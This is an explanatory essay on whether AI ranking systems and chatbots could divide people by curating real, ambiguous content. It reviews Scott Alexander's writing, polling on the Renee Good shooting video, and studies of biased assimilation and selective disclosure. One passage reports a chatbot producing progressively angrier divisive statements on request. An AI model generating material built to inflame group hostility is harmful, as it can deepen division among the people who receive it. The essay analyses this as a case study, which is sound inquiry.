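# Can AI systems divide people by selecting real content rather than faking it?

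## The claim and the terms it rests on

Recommender systems select which posts, videos and news items people see online, and chatbots select which facts to put in an answer. One claim is that both could drive groups of people apart by finding and promoting real material, with little or no fabrication. The more familiar worry about AI and political conflict is deepfakes, which are realistic recordings of events that never happened.

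In a hypothetical case, a bystander films 20 seconds of a scuffle between a protester and a steward outside a town hall, starting just after the first contact. The protester's arm goes up, the steward grabs it, and both fall. People who sympathize with the protest see a steward attacking someone who was shielding their face, while people who oppose it see a protester taking a swing at someone doing a job. Because the clip draws many replies, a video app's ranking software shows it to a million more people. Nobody has cut, relabeled or altered the footage. It would pass a forensic examination, and it would pass a fact-check if the caption gave the right town and day. If the claim is correct, the clip may still leave the two groups thinking worse of each other.

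### Four kinds of content

Authentic content is a recording, document or statement that is what it purports to be and that nobody has altered in substance. Fabricated content is anything a person or program has invented, generated or altered so that it shows or describes something that did not happen. No item can be both. Authentic content is miscontextualized when someone presents it with a false time, place, source or description. It is ambiguous when it supports more than one reading, so that informed viewers can reach opposite conclusions.

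Four short examples, all made up:

| Item | Where it belongs | What a check would find false |
|---|---|---|
| A generated video of a mayor pocketing an envelope of cash | Fabricated | The event |
| A real photograph of a flooded street in 2012, posted as this morning's | Miscontextualized | The date |
| The scuffle clip, with the right place and day | Ambiguous | Nothing |
| The headline "Three patients die after taking new heart drug", from a trial in which five patients died in an equally large group on a dummy pill | Authentic, but misleading | Nothing |

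The headline is the awkward case because it is true but leaves most readers with the wrong idea. It is hardly ambiguous, since two readers who both knew about the five other deaths would have little to argue about. Mentioning those deaths would correct the wrong impression, but it is much less clear whether any missing fact would do the same for the scuffle clip.

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, a study of misleading public statements, gives a definition that fits the headline. Yi measures how misleading a message is by the distance between the interpretation it encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not its individual statements are true. The study's main example is a real post about American poverty. The post gave accurate changes in an official poverty measure under two presidents, and encouraged readers to conclude that Donald Trump's policies had lowered poverty and Joe Biden's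 had raised it. It gave too little weight to the pandemic, the temporary relief programs of those years and the choice of poverty measure. Yi classes this as omission or selective presentation, separate from both fabrication and miscontextualization.

Yi also found that most of the misleading messages in the dataset worked by means other than outright fabrication. This finding gives the claim only limited support. The messages came from a collection of claims that fact-checkers had already picked out, so they aren't a representative sample of what people see. Yi's other categories also include exaggeration and misattribution, which often involve a plain falsehood. Under the definitions above, an inflated statistic counts as fabricated even if no one has doctored a picture.

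Trimmed clips can also be hard to classify. An editor who cuts the first ten seconds of a clip leaves every remaining frame intact but may still change what the clip seems to show. Under the definition, the classification depends on whether the cut altered the substance, and people will sometimes disagree about that. The scuffle case doesn't raise this problem because the bystander just started recording late.

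### What it means for a recommender system to optimize

A recommender system is software that picks a short, ordered list of items for each user from a large pool. A typical system first gathers candidates, such as a few hundred recent posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. It then uses the past behavior of this user and similar users to estimate how likely the user is to click, like, reply to, share or keep watching each post. It combines these estimates into a single score for each post and shows the highest-scoring posts in order. Finally, it records what the user does and uses those records to improve its next estimates. This method is usually called engagement-based ranking.

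When engineers say that such a system optimizes engagement, they mean that someone has chosen a measurable quantity, such as replies plus minutes watched, and that an automatic procedure keeps adjusting the system's internal numbers to raise it. The system can promote a quarrel without having any concept of one. Suppose that 4% of viewers like a clip of a street festival and 0.1% reply to it, while 2% like the scuffle clip and 3% reply. A ranker that adds the two percentages gives the festival 4.1 and the scuffle 5, so it places the scuffle first. A ranker that counts only likes places the festival first. Real formulas combine many more signals, but this example shows that the ranking depends heavily on which reactions a company counts and how much weight it gives them. Engagement-based ranking therefore does not, by definition, put divisive posts ahead.

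Curation is choosing, ordering and framing existing items for an audience, as newspaper editors did long before computers. The claim covers two kinds of AI system that can do this. A ranking system, unlike an editor, chooses separately for each reader and learns from each reader's response. A chatbot instructed to persuade people is meant to change their opinions rather than get clicks, but it can also work by selecting from true information.

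### Disagreement and dislike

"Polarization" has several meanings. Two people who have watched the scuffle clip may disagree about an issue, such as whether the council should restrict protests near public buildings, or about a fact, such as who swung first. They may also have come to dislike and distrust people on the other side. Political scientists call this dislike affective polarization, meaning the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and how warmly they feel toward the other.

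Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks respondents to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the opposing party 30 has a gap of 45 points. Researchers average these gaps across respondents and compare the averages between groups or over time. The measure is simple, but it doesn't distinguish people cooling toward their opponents from people warming to their own side, which is less worrying. Respondents may also be thinking of the other party's politicians rather than its voters.

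Issue disagreement, factual disagreement and dislike can each change without the others changing. Neighbors who vote for opposite tax policies may still lend each other tools, and people can loathe one another while agreeing on nearly everything of substance. So evidence that a feed changed what people believe, or what they want from the government, does not by itself show that it made them dislike each other more. Nor does evidence that it increased dislike show that it changed their beliefs or policy preferences.

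### An essay and a short story

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under that pen name, put forward an early version of the idea in *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014). He argued that disputed cases spread further than clear ones. The New Statesman, a British magazine, ran an edited version of the essay a few weeks later as *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics* (2015).

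Alexander starts with the animal-rights group PETA, which offered to pay the water bills of needy families in Detroit if they gave up meat. The offer drew a lot of anger and coverage. Vegan Outreach, a charity in the same field whose work Alexander considers unimpeachable, draws neither. He calls this the PETA Principle: "the more controversial something is, the more it gets talked about."

Alexander gives two explanations for this. Supporting a claim that everyone accepts reveals nothing about a person's loyalties, so people who want to show commitment are drawn to doubtful cases. Disputed cases also attract opposition, because each side's angry posts give the other side something to answer. By his account, users of the blogging site Tumblr could answer a post only by republishing it to their own followers with a comment underneath, so every rebuttal also spread the original post.

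The evidence in the essay is suggestive at best. It mainly compares two black men whom police killed in 2014: Michael Brown, shot in Ferguson, Missouri, and Eric Garner, choked in New York a month earlier. Alexander argues that Brown's death became the national story because people could dispute what had happened, whereas almost everyone condemned Garner's, which was on video. He cites a Pew poll in which 73% of white respondents with an opinion sided with the officer in Brown's case and 63% sided with Garner in his. The poll supports him less than it seems to, because white opinion was closer to an even split over Garner than over Brown. The difference in divisiveness would have to show up between white and black respondents, or between parties, and Alexander gives no such figures for the two cases. His other numbers come from a single blog, his own, whose readers probably liked an argument.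 Posts about charity drew around 2,000 views there, and the most contentious ones around 16,000.

Alexander identifies police body cameras as the protesters' concrete demand. Support for them was around 80% in informal American polls before the Ferguson story and around 90% afterward, with 79% of Republicans in favor. Over the same months, white respondents' confidence that their local police treated the races equally rose from 35% to 52%, while black respondents' confidence fell, as did the share of Americans who called race relations good. Before-and-after polls cannot establish what caused these changes, and Alexander puts little trust in the early camera polls. But if he reads the polls correctly, people grew more hostile over the case while agreeing about the remedy.

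The essay ends by imagining online media becoming a machine built to "search the world for the most controversial and counterproductive issues" and to crowd out everything else. Such a machine would select issues and would not need to invent any. Alexander meant it as a metaphor for a media system that nobody controls, in which activists, editors and readers each respond to their own incentives. A ranking system that serves a billion people and pursues one objective is much closer to a literal version. Still, the essay is about disputed cases in general, including some where the dispute is over whether the event happened. Another of its examples is a Rolling Stone report of a rape at the University of Virginia, which had been discredited by the time Alexander wrote.

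Four years later he returned to the subject in a short story, "Sort by Controversial", which he posted on 30 October 2018. In it, programmers train a neural network to predict controversy, using comments from Reddit, a discussion site where readers can sort posts by how controversial they are. The narrator recalls that the network worked from an archive of 1.7 billion comments and began by producing hypothetical scenarios about American politics (Alexander, 2021, an excerpt published with an audio reading). The programmers then try it on themselves. In a passage that the weblog Boing Boing reprinted, the network produces a proposal for the design of the company's own software. The narrator and one senior colleague find it obviously terrible, while Shiri, the programmer who ran the network, and another senior colleague find it obviously right and believe it was the plan all along. Soon the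 four of them are fighting. The program is called Shiri's Scissor in the story, and readers came to use "scissor statement" for any sentence that splits people in this way.

The story is not evidence that such sentences exist. It also differs from the claim on a central point, because its machine generates new statements rather than selecting existing ones. *Scissors statements*, written by users of the forum LessWrong, blurs this distinction slightly by defining the term as a sentence "selected to cause incendiary disagreements". The distinction matters in practice because a machine that writes scenarios can try anything, but readers can question whether those scenarios happened. Selecting real content limits the machine to what already exists, but whatever it finds counts as fact.

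One LessWrong member tried to get scissor statements out of the free version of ChatGPT. The member asked it to explain the story, then to list divisive statements on social issues, and then, over several rounds, to make them angrier and more personal. ChatGPT produced familiar positions on issues such as guns, vaccines and abortion, in heated language. Other members were mostly unimpressed. They pointed out that the statements took sides in well-known controversies and relied on words such as "willfully ignorant" to provoke, whereas a scissor statement should seem obviously true to some readers and obviously false to others. The member later spent an hour sharpening a single statement, without much success. Some readers were more bothered that the chatbot had complied at all. The experiment dates from about the time of GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so it is a poor guide to what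 a chatbot could write today. It also did not test whether a chatbot could divide people by selecting real content.

A more serious objection came from readers of the story in the MetaFilter thread *Sort By Controversial* (2019). One commenter argued that Alexander had causation backwards, and that controversial headlines are flashpoints for divisions that already exist. Another noted that people usually have reasons for disagreeing. On this view, a real scissor statement would have to cut across existing political camps, like the photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. A third thought the story exaggerated but defended a modest version of it, in which some systems have an incentive to find and amplify statements that set groups against each other. These are the opinions of pseudonymous commenters, but the objection deserves an answer. If an item only exposes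 a division, angry replies to it don't show that anyone has become more hostile. But a division that people rarely notice may do less harm than one they encounter every day. To settle which effect is larger, researchers would have to measure hostility before and after exposure, or with and without it.

### The argument in six premises

The claim's conclusion is that authenticity checks, such as signed records of a file's origin or watermarks on AI-generated media, miss the main danger. The argument for this depends on six premises, which are easier to test separately because different evidence would count against each.

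1. Real, ambiguous items divide viewers. This would be in trouble if members of opposing groups watched the same unedited footage and gave much the same account of it, or if their accounts differed but the differences had nothing to do with group membership. It would also suffer if the disagreement disappeared once viewers saw a longer recording, because the fault would then lie with the missing footage.

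2. A selection of true items can mislead. Psychologists use the term selection neglect for treating the items one has been shown as if they were a fair sample. If people routinely allowed for the way someone had picked their information, so that a lopsided set of true reports left their estimates about where a balanced set would, this premise would fail.

3. Engagement-based ranking favors divisive items. The natural test is an audit study, which measures from outside what a ranking system shows, usually against a baseline such as a chronological feed. An audit that found no more divisive material in the ranked feed would count against the premise. So, in a less obvious way, would one that found more, if the excess consisted of insults and falsehoods. Divisive content and ambiguous content overlap, but an insult can be highly divisive without being ambiguous at all, and the argument needs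 rankers to favor real items that people read in different ways.

4. Such selection raises polarization. Here the best evidence would be experiments that change the feeds of randomly chosen users for some weeks and then compare their thermometer ratings with those of everyone else. A result near zero would count against the premise, provided the study was large enough to detect an effect worth caring about. Even then a defender could reply that feeds change politicians and journalists as well, and through them the users whose own feeds stayed the same, which an experiment on individuals would miss.

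5. More capable AI strengthens the effect. Suppose that stronger models turned out no better than weaker ones, or than a competent human editor, at choosing true items that inflame or persuade. Or suppose that they did persuade better, but by making things up. Either finding would hurt the premise. It could also fail because of what companies do with the added capability: a system that can predict which posts will split an audience can probably also predict which ones both sides will value. Ranking by that second prediction has a name, bridging-based ranking.

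6. The effect outweighs that of fabrication. The harm from any class of content depends roughly on how many people see it and how much it moves each of them. A fake may do more per viewing and still do less in total, if few people ever see it. To refute the premise, someone would have to estimate both quantities for both classes, on the same outcome, and find that fabricated content comes out ahead. Evidence about reach alone, or about persuasiveness alone, would not be enough.

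A reader who gave each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole set only about a 26% chance. The premises are not independent, because if ambiguous footage divides people sharply, rankers also have more to gain by promoting it. The true figure should therefore be somewhat higher, but six uncertain premises still leave considerable doubt. Part of the argument still holds if some premises are false. If only the sixth is false, authenticity checks still miss a danger, though perhaps a smaller one than fabrication. If only the fifth is false, the danger is real but comes from the ranking systems that companies already run, and better models will not make it worse. The argument depends most on the fourth, because if selection does not increase polarization, the feed may misinform or annoy people but has not divided them.

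## Why people disagree about the same real footage

In a 1950s study, students at two American colleges disagreed about whether the referee made the right calls in a football game between their teams. Researchers have since run similar tests with footage of protests, arrests and a car chase, and viewers' accounts again matched their loyalties. This supports part of the first premise, that real, ambiguous items divide viewers. But footage may only expose an existing division, and few studies have tested whether watching it widens that division.

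### One protest, two captions

In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked about 200 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a case where protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked the way into a building, while the protesters said they had only been arguing passionately. Everyone watched the same video. The researchers told half of the participants that it showed an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic, and the other half that it showed a protest outside a military recruitment center against "don't ask, don't tell", the rule that gay service members had to hide their sexuality.

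The researchers also sorted participants by worldview on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (favoring traditional roles and authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should meet everyone's basic needs). The percentages below are the share of each group that said the protesters had blocked pedestrians.

| Worldview | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment center |
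|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |

Both hierarchical groups saw more blocking when they thought the protest was against the military's rule, and both egalitarian groups saw more when they thought it was against abortion. Each percentage is based on about 25 people, so the individual figures are rough, but the results for all four groups were in the direction the researchers had predicted.

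Both captions were false. In his blog post about the study, *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, Kahan explains that the team could not find stock footage that would pass for either kind of protest. They instead used scenes from 90 minutes of film shot when the Westboro Church, a group known for preaching against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew a large counterdemonstration. They then checked that viewers would believe either story. The video was therefore miscontextualized, and a fact-checker could have caught it. The differences between the columns show how much a false caption can change viewers' responses. The differences within a column are closer to the premise, because those viewers saw the same footage with the same description and still differed by as much as 48 points.

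Some of that difference may be about what words mean. Two people can see a pedestrian step around a protester and disagree about whether that counts as blocking. Some people may also know what they saw but give the answer that helps their side. The researchers attribute the results to unconscious bias, but survey answers alone can't rule out these other explanations.

### A chase that most viewers saw the same way

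Police in Georgia tried to stop Victor Harris for speeding one night in 2001, and he fled. After a chase of about nine miles, an officer, Timothy Scott, rammed Harris's car, and the crash left Harris paralyzed. Harris sued, but in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Scott, holding that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's version of events given the video from the police cars. The Court put the video on its website so that anyone could check.

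Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video of the chase to about 1,350 Americans, along with a list of facts that both sides in the case accepted. About 75% agreed that the danger justified ramming the car, and 74% thought Harris was more to blame than the police for the risk to the public. Opinion was more evenly split on whether the chase had been worth the danger, and 45% said it had not.

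The authors emphasize the disagreements between groups. Black respondents were the most sympathetic to Harris, averaging 3.51 on a six-point scale of agreement that deadly force was justified, against 4.55 for white respondents. Democrats averaged 4.07 and Republicans 4.82, both above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so the average Democrat also leaned toward seeing the force as justified. The two parties were closest, 0.29 points apart, on whether Harris's driving had put the public at great risk of death, and furthest apart, at 0.85 points, on whether the chase had been worth it. Democrats and Republicans seem to have seen the driving in much the same way and differed more over what the police should have done about it.

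Kahan and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how people with particular combinations of traits would respond. It predicted that 94% of rich, very conservative white men from the West would blame Harris more than the police, compared with 29% of low-income, liberal Black women from the Northeast. Most people fall somewhere between these two profiles. Together, the measured traits explained only about 4% to 14% of the variation in people's answers, depending on the question. The study also had no comparison group that read about the chase without watching it, so it can't show whether the video widened or narrowed the disagreement.

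*Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (Sommers, 2016) tested whether people's attitudes to the police affect how they judge real footage, and whether video reduces that effect compared with written accounts. In the first study, 1,361 Americans watched three real police encounters. The more strongly people identified with the police, the less likely they were to say that an officer had displayed or used a weapon, a question that should leave little room for interpretation. In the second study, 246 people learned about a violent arrest in one of four ways. Some watched 49 seconds of dashboard video, while others read an eyewitness account, the officer's account, or both the officer's and the citizen's accounts. Prior attitudes to the police affected people's judgments about equally in all four groups, but with only about 60 people in each group, the study could have missed a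 moderate difference.

The one distinct effect of video was that people who identified strongly with the police were more certain of their verdict after watching than after reading. Sommers worries that people who are sure they have seen the truth will regard those who disagree as unreasonable. This is one way a factual dispute could turn into dislike, though she did not measure dislike.

Some footage does settle arguments. In 2015 Michael Slager, a police officer in South Carolina, shot Walter Scott and said he had feared for his life. A bystander's video then showed Scott running away. Prosecutors quickly charged Slager with murder, and fellow officers did little to defend him. Sommers leaves such cases out of her study because the videos exposed false accounts. These cases don't contradict the premise, since the footage isn't ambiguous.

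### The shooting of Renee Good

On 7 January 2026, Jonathan Ross, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Renee Good as she drove away from agents in Minneapolis. The Trump administration had sent large numbers of immigration agents to the city, and many residents opposed them.

FactCheck.org's *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video* (2026) describes the two earliest bystander videos. An SUV appears to be partly blocking the street. One officer walks up to the driver's window and reaches for the door handle, while another walks around to the front of the SUV. In the next five seconds, the SUV backs up and then moves forward, and the officer in front draws his gun and fires while moving to the side.

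President Donald Trump posted one of the videos, filmed from a distance, and wrote that Good had "violently, willfully, and viciously" run over the officer. A second video, filmed closer to the car, spread widely later that day. It showed that the car had not run over the officer, but left it unclear whether the car had hit him. Trump's post therefore combined real footage with a description that was false on at least one point.

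The two sides still disagreed after the closer video appeared. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, said Ross had fired in self-defense, and she called Good's actions domestic terrorism. Vice President JD Vance said Good had tried to ram Ross. Jacob Frey, the city's Democratic mayor, said that after seeing the video he considered the self-defense claim "bullshit". Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, said he had concluded from the video that Ross had murdered Good.

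On 9 January several news organizations obtained a third video, apparently from Ross's own phone. By then a New York Times analysis of several angles had found that the car appeared to be turning away from the officer as he opened fire. John Black, a former police officer who testifies as an expert witness, asked whether Ross could have noticed the turn in time. More cameras could show the car's path more precisely, but they couldn't record what Ross perceived or what Good intended.

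No court has ruled on these questions. State investigators first worked with the FBI, but the FBI soon took sole charge. In July federal officials gave the county's chief prosecutor hard drives of evidence they had previously withheld (Wermus, *Metro Surge shootings*, 2026). By the end of August the federal government had not pursued charges against agents over the best-known shootings of the Minneapolis operation (Kurtz, *What Happened to Promised Federal Charges Against That Freed ICE Agent?*, 2026). At the start of October, YAC News reported that Ross still faced no charges (*Renee Good's family sues ICE agent Jonathan Ross, Stephen Miller*, 2026). Renee Good's family filed two civil suits in federal court on 1 October (Wild and Riess, *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials*, 2026). The family alleges wrongful death and other violations of federal law (AP, *Renee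 Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing*, 2026).

### What happened when pollsters showed the videos

YouGov (2026), a polling company, surveyed Americans about the shooting in a poll with The Economist on 16–19 January. It found that 73% said they had seen video of the shooting, including 78% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans still disagreed about basic facts. Among Republicans, 67% said that the car had hit an agent, compared with 13% of Democrats. Similarly, 61% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats said that Good had threatened agents, and 53% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats said that she had tried to run one over. Overall, 56% of Americans thought the shooting was not justified and 29% thought it was.

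The poll also included an experiment. Before asking about the shooting, YouGov offered a random half of respondents two brief videos of it, and 90% of them agreed to watch. The table compares those who watched with the half who weren't offered the videos. For each question, it shows the party results that YouGov reported, along with the results for independents.

| Answer | Group | Not offered the videos | Watched the videos |
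|---|---|---|---|
| Good did not follow agents' orders | Democrats | 27% | 47% |
| | Independents | 45% | 65% |
| Good did not threaten agents | Republicans | 9% | 24% |
| | Independents | 46% | 60% |
| Good was not trying to run over an agent | Republicans | 14% | 23% |
| | Independents | 49% | 61% |
| The shooting was not justified | Republicans | 16% | 24% |
| | Independents | 53% | 64% |

Democrats moved toward the Republican view on whether Good had followed orders, and Republicans moved toward the Democratic view on the other three questions. YouGov concludes that the videos slightly reduced the gaps between the parties. The reduction does seem slight, since about three-quarters of the Republicans who had just watched the videos still did not say the shooting was unjustified.

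YouGov cautions that the right-hand column leaves out people who declined to watch, while the column beside it still includes similar people. If those who declined were more partisan, the videos would look more effective than they were. YouGov therefore made a second comparison using only people who had already seen video of the shooting, because 95% of them were willing to watch again. Among Democrats in this group, the share saying that Good did not follow orders increased by 12 points, compared with 20 in the first comparison. Among Republicans, the share calling the shooting unjustified increased by 13 points, compared with 8 in the first.

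The people who declined can't account for the whole effect. Seven percent of Republicans declined. Even if none of them would have called the shooting unjustified, the share among all Republicans who received the offer would be about 22%, still above 16%. Eleven percent of Democrats declined, and the same calculation puts the share saying that Good did not follow orders at about 42%, compared with 27%. Chance is a bigger concern for the smaller differences. Economist/YouGov polls usually interview about 1,500 adults, which would put a little over 200 Republicans in each half, and a difference of 8 points is near the limit of what a sample of that size can detect.

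These results weaken the premise as it stands, because the footage was real and fitted more than one account, yet showing it to people brought them slightly closer together. The premise may hold up better if the division comes from the choice of angle, clip or caption. In that case, a fuller view could narrow a gap that a partial one had widened. The protest experiment shows that a caption can have a large effect, though the captions it tested were false. In the YouGov poll, 11% of Republicans who had already seen video of the shooting, and were not shown it again in the survey, called the shooting unjustified, compared with 16% of Republicans overall. They may have first seen the video with commentary from their own side, but they may instead have been stronger partisans who followed the story more closely, so the comparison is only suggestive.

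### Does evidence drive people apart?

The usual explanation for such disagreements is biased assimilation, which means accepting evidence that supports one's own view too easily and judging opposing evidence too harshly. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the classic experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They gave 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against, two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students thought the study that supported their view was better done, and they reported holding that view more strongly after reading both.

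Later researchers have often confirmed that people judge evidence this way but have had trouble reproducing the effect on people's views. Students in the original study estimated how much their own views had changed. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Arthur Miller and colleagues, 1993) compared people's answers before and after reading and found little sign that the two sides had moved apart, although some participants believed they had become more extreme. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, 2020) reported larger randomized experiments, including one on the death penalty, in which evidence generally moved supporters and opponents in the same direction.

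In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock found the same pattern across many survey experiments. When people who start far apart get new information, they usually move a small distance in the same direction, so they stay about as far apart. The YouGov results fit this well, since both groups moved the same way and by similar amounts on every question in the table. The gap between the parties could still narrow, probably because one party had little room to move. Almost no Democrats thought Good had threatened anyone, so the videos could hardly lower that figure.

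Parallel updating is compatible with the Kahan studies, which measured people's opinions after they watched the footage but not how much those opinions had changed. However, most of Coppock's evidence comes from information with a clear direction, such as an argument for a policy. He also distinguishes information from cues about which position a group supports, and these cues can push people's opinions apart. When a president posts a clip with a verdict attached, viewers get both information and a cue.

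### How an unclear clip can push two people apart

Under Bayes' rule, a person's new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Two people who agree on the ratio multiply by the same number, so their beliefs must move in the same direction. The same evidence can move them in opposite directions only if they disagree about the ratio.

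Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that the protester started the scuffle outside the town hall, which is odds of 7 to 3. Ben thinks the chance is 30%, or 3 to 7. Suppose a clear recording turns up, and both agree that it is twice as likely to exist if the steward started the fight. Ana's odds on the protester fall to 7 to 6, or 54%. Ben's fall to 3 to 14, or 18%. Both have moved toward blaming the steward, and the gap between them has narrowed from 40 percentage points to 36.

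Now suppose they see only the bystander's clip, in which the protester's arm goes up. If a raised arm is equally likely whoever started the fight, the ratio is 1 and neither should change their estimate. But each first decides what the arm is doing. Ana, who already suspects the protester, sees a punch, while Ben sees someone shielding their face. Each then remembers that interpretation as if it were clear evidence, twice as likely under their own theory as under the other. Ana's odds rise to 14 to 3, or 82%, and Ben's fall to 3 to 14, or 18%. The gap is now 65 points, and a second clip of the same kind would widen it to 81.

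Roland Fryer, Philipp Harms and Matthew Jackson (2019) build a general model from this mistake in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. People in the model interpret each unclear signal in light of what they already believe, then remember the interpretation instead of the signal. If enough signals are unclear, two people who see the same signals can become almost certain of opposite conclusions. They also ran an online experiment with summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants tended to interpret unclear summaries in line with their existing beliefs, and more than half updated their beliefs in the polarizing way the model describes.

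Ana and Ben could also move apart without making any mistake if their past experiences differed. Ana may have seen protesters throw punches at other events, while Ben may have seen stewards attack people for no reason. They would then have different likelihood ratios for a raised arm, and the same arithmetic would move them apart. Experience may explain part of the gap between Black and white viewers of the Georgia chase, since Kahan and colleagues expected Black respondents to have had worse encounters with the police. But older respondents in the study did not find the driving less dangerous, although Justice John Paul Stevens had suggested in his dissent that they would because they had learned to drive on two-lane roads.

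An ordinary Bayesian can't expect new evidence to make them more confident in a particular view, because the possible rises and falls in confidence balance out. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Kevin Dorst proves that this can fail when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a reasonable person can't be sure how to respond to it. One of his examples is a word puzzle with missing letters. Someone who finds a word knows that the puzzle has a solution, but someone who finds none can't tell whether there was none or they missed it. Searching a video for signs of the other side's guilt may be similar, since a viewer who spots a fist learns much more than one who spots nothing. If each side searches only for what would help its own case, the two could predictably drift apart, even though each search was a reasonable way to learn more. Dorst's argument shows that this is possible, but not how often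 it happens with real videos.

If biased assimilation is strong enough to polarize people, opposing groups' views should move further apart after they watch a clip. Under parallel updating, their views should move in the same direction. In the Fryer model, the outcome depends on how unclear the evidence is. The YouGov results count against the first prediction, at least for the two videos in the survey.

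They also suggest that how unclear a video is depends on what viewers are asked about it. The videos changed answers most on whether Good had followed orders, by 20 points among both Democrats and independents. They changed answers by 8 to 12 points on whether she had meant to run an agent over and whether the shooting was justified, questions that require viewers to infer an intention or make a judgment. This pattern fits the Fryer model, but the evidence is four questions from one poll about one event, and in the model's strongest cases the groups would have moved apart.

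Where people look also affects how they judge footage. Sommers describes eye-tracking experiments by Yael Granot and colleagues, who showed people videos of altercations, including some between police officers and citizens. How much viewers identified with the police affected their judgment of the officer only among those who looked at him often. The researchers got the same result when they told people whom to watch. This could help explain why camera angle matters, because whoever chooses or crops a clip also influences whom its viewers watch.

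## How a selection of true items can mislead

Someone who picks 20 clips for an audience, rather than one, also influences what viewers think usually happens, even if every clip is complete, correctly labeled and clear. The second premise is that people fail to allow for this selection. Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that premise, because under certain conditions a person who can leave things out but can't lie gains nothing by leaving them out.

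### How silence can give a seller away

Suppose a seller knows the quality of a product, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller can prove the number to a buyer or say nothing, and wants the buyer to think it is high. If all sellers kept quiet, a buyer would guess 3, the average. A seller with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by proving it. Once they do, silence means a 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer's guess drops to 2, so sellers with a 3 speak up as well. The guess then drops to 1.5, which gives sellers with a 2 a reason to speak. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain, so the buyer can read silence as a 1.

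Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold data but can't misreport it. Sanford Grossman independently published a similar result the same year. Milgrom's result that the salesman discloses everything assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding.

A social media feed meets neither condition. Viewers have time for only a few of the clips that exist, and they don't know what the others show. An omission doesn't look suspicious, because every feed leaves out nearly everything.

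*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case much closer to this one. In its model, a sender has N pieces of genuine but imperfect evidence and can show at most K of them. The sender shows the K most favorable, and the receiver knows this. As N grows, the receiver eventually learns almost nothing from the evidence. Suppose that 60% of a good restaurant's customers leave happy, compared with 20% of a bad one's. A happy review from one random customer triples the odds that the restaurant is good. If the owner picked that review from 50, it barely changes the odds, because even a bad restaurant would almost certainly have at least one happy customer among 50.

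A person who understands how the items were selected ends up uninformed rather than misled. Two such people with opposite feeds would have little reason to move apart in their views. Selecting real content can therefore divide people only if many of them misjudge the selection or don't think about it.

A skilled sender can also make the selection hard to spot. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), an effective strategy is to exaggerate and then supply enough real data to resemble an honest sample from a world where the exaggerated claim is true. Such a sample would usually include some unfavorable items. By this logic, 15 clips of police misconduct mixed with five harmless ones might persuade a wary viewer more than 20 clips of misconduct would.

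### How people treat what they can't see

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game much like the one with the seller. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. The sender earned more if the other player, the receiver, guessed high. Senders reported favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and how much senders withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

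Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied people who knew exactly how a program had selected their information. In a laboratory at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The program then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed, adding numbers from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

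In one round, the first number was 150, and the program then showed 110, 150 and 110. Anyone who had guessed "above" could infer that the two missing numbers were below 100, so 70 was the best guess for each. Averaging all six numbers then gives 110, whereas averaging only the four visible ones gives 130. The 74 participants in this group answered 119 on average. A comparison group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, and answered 110.

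Enke measures neglect on a scale from 0, for someone who draws the right inference, to 1, for someone who ignores the missing numbers. Across all eight rounds, neglect was on average 0.4 to 0.6 higher than in the comparison group. About half of the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to identify the rule they were following, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the missing numbers or didn't correct at all, so the average describes few of them.

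Almost 80% of participants could work out the average of numbers above or below 100 when Enke asked them directly, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see roughly halved their neglect of those numbers. Neglect increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the missing ones were just as easy to infer. Enke concludes that for many people the missing numbers never came to mind. Feedback on six earlier rounds made no difference, although repeated feedback did in a game that Jin and colleagues ran. A person scrolling through a feed rarely gets feedback on how common the events in it are.

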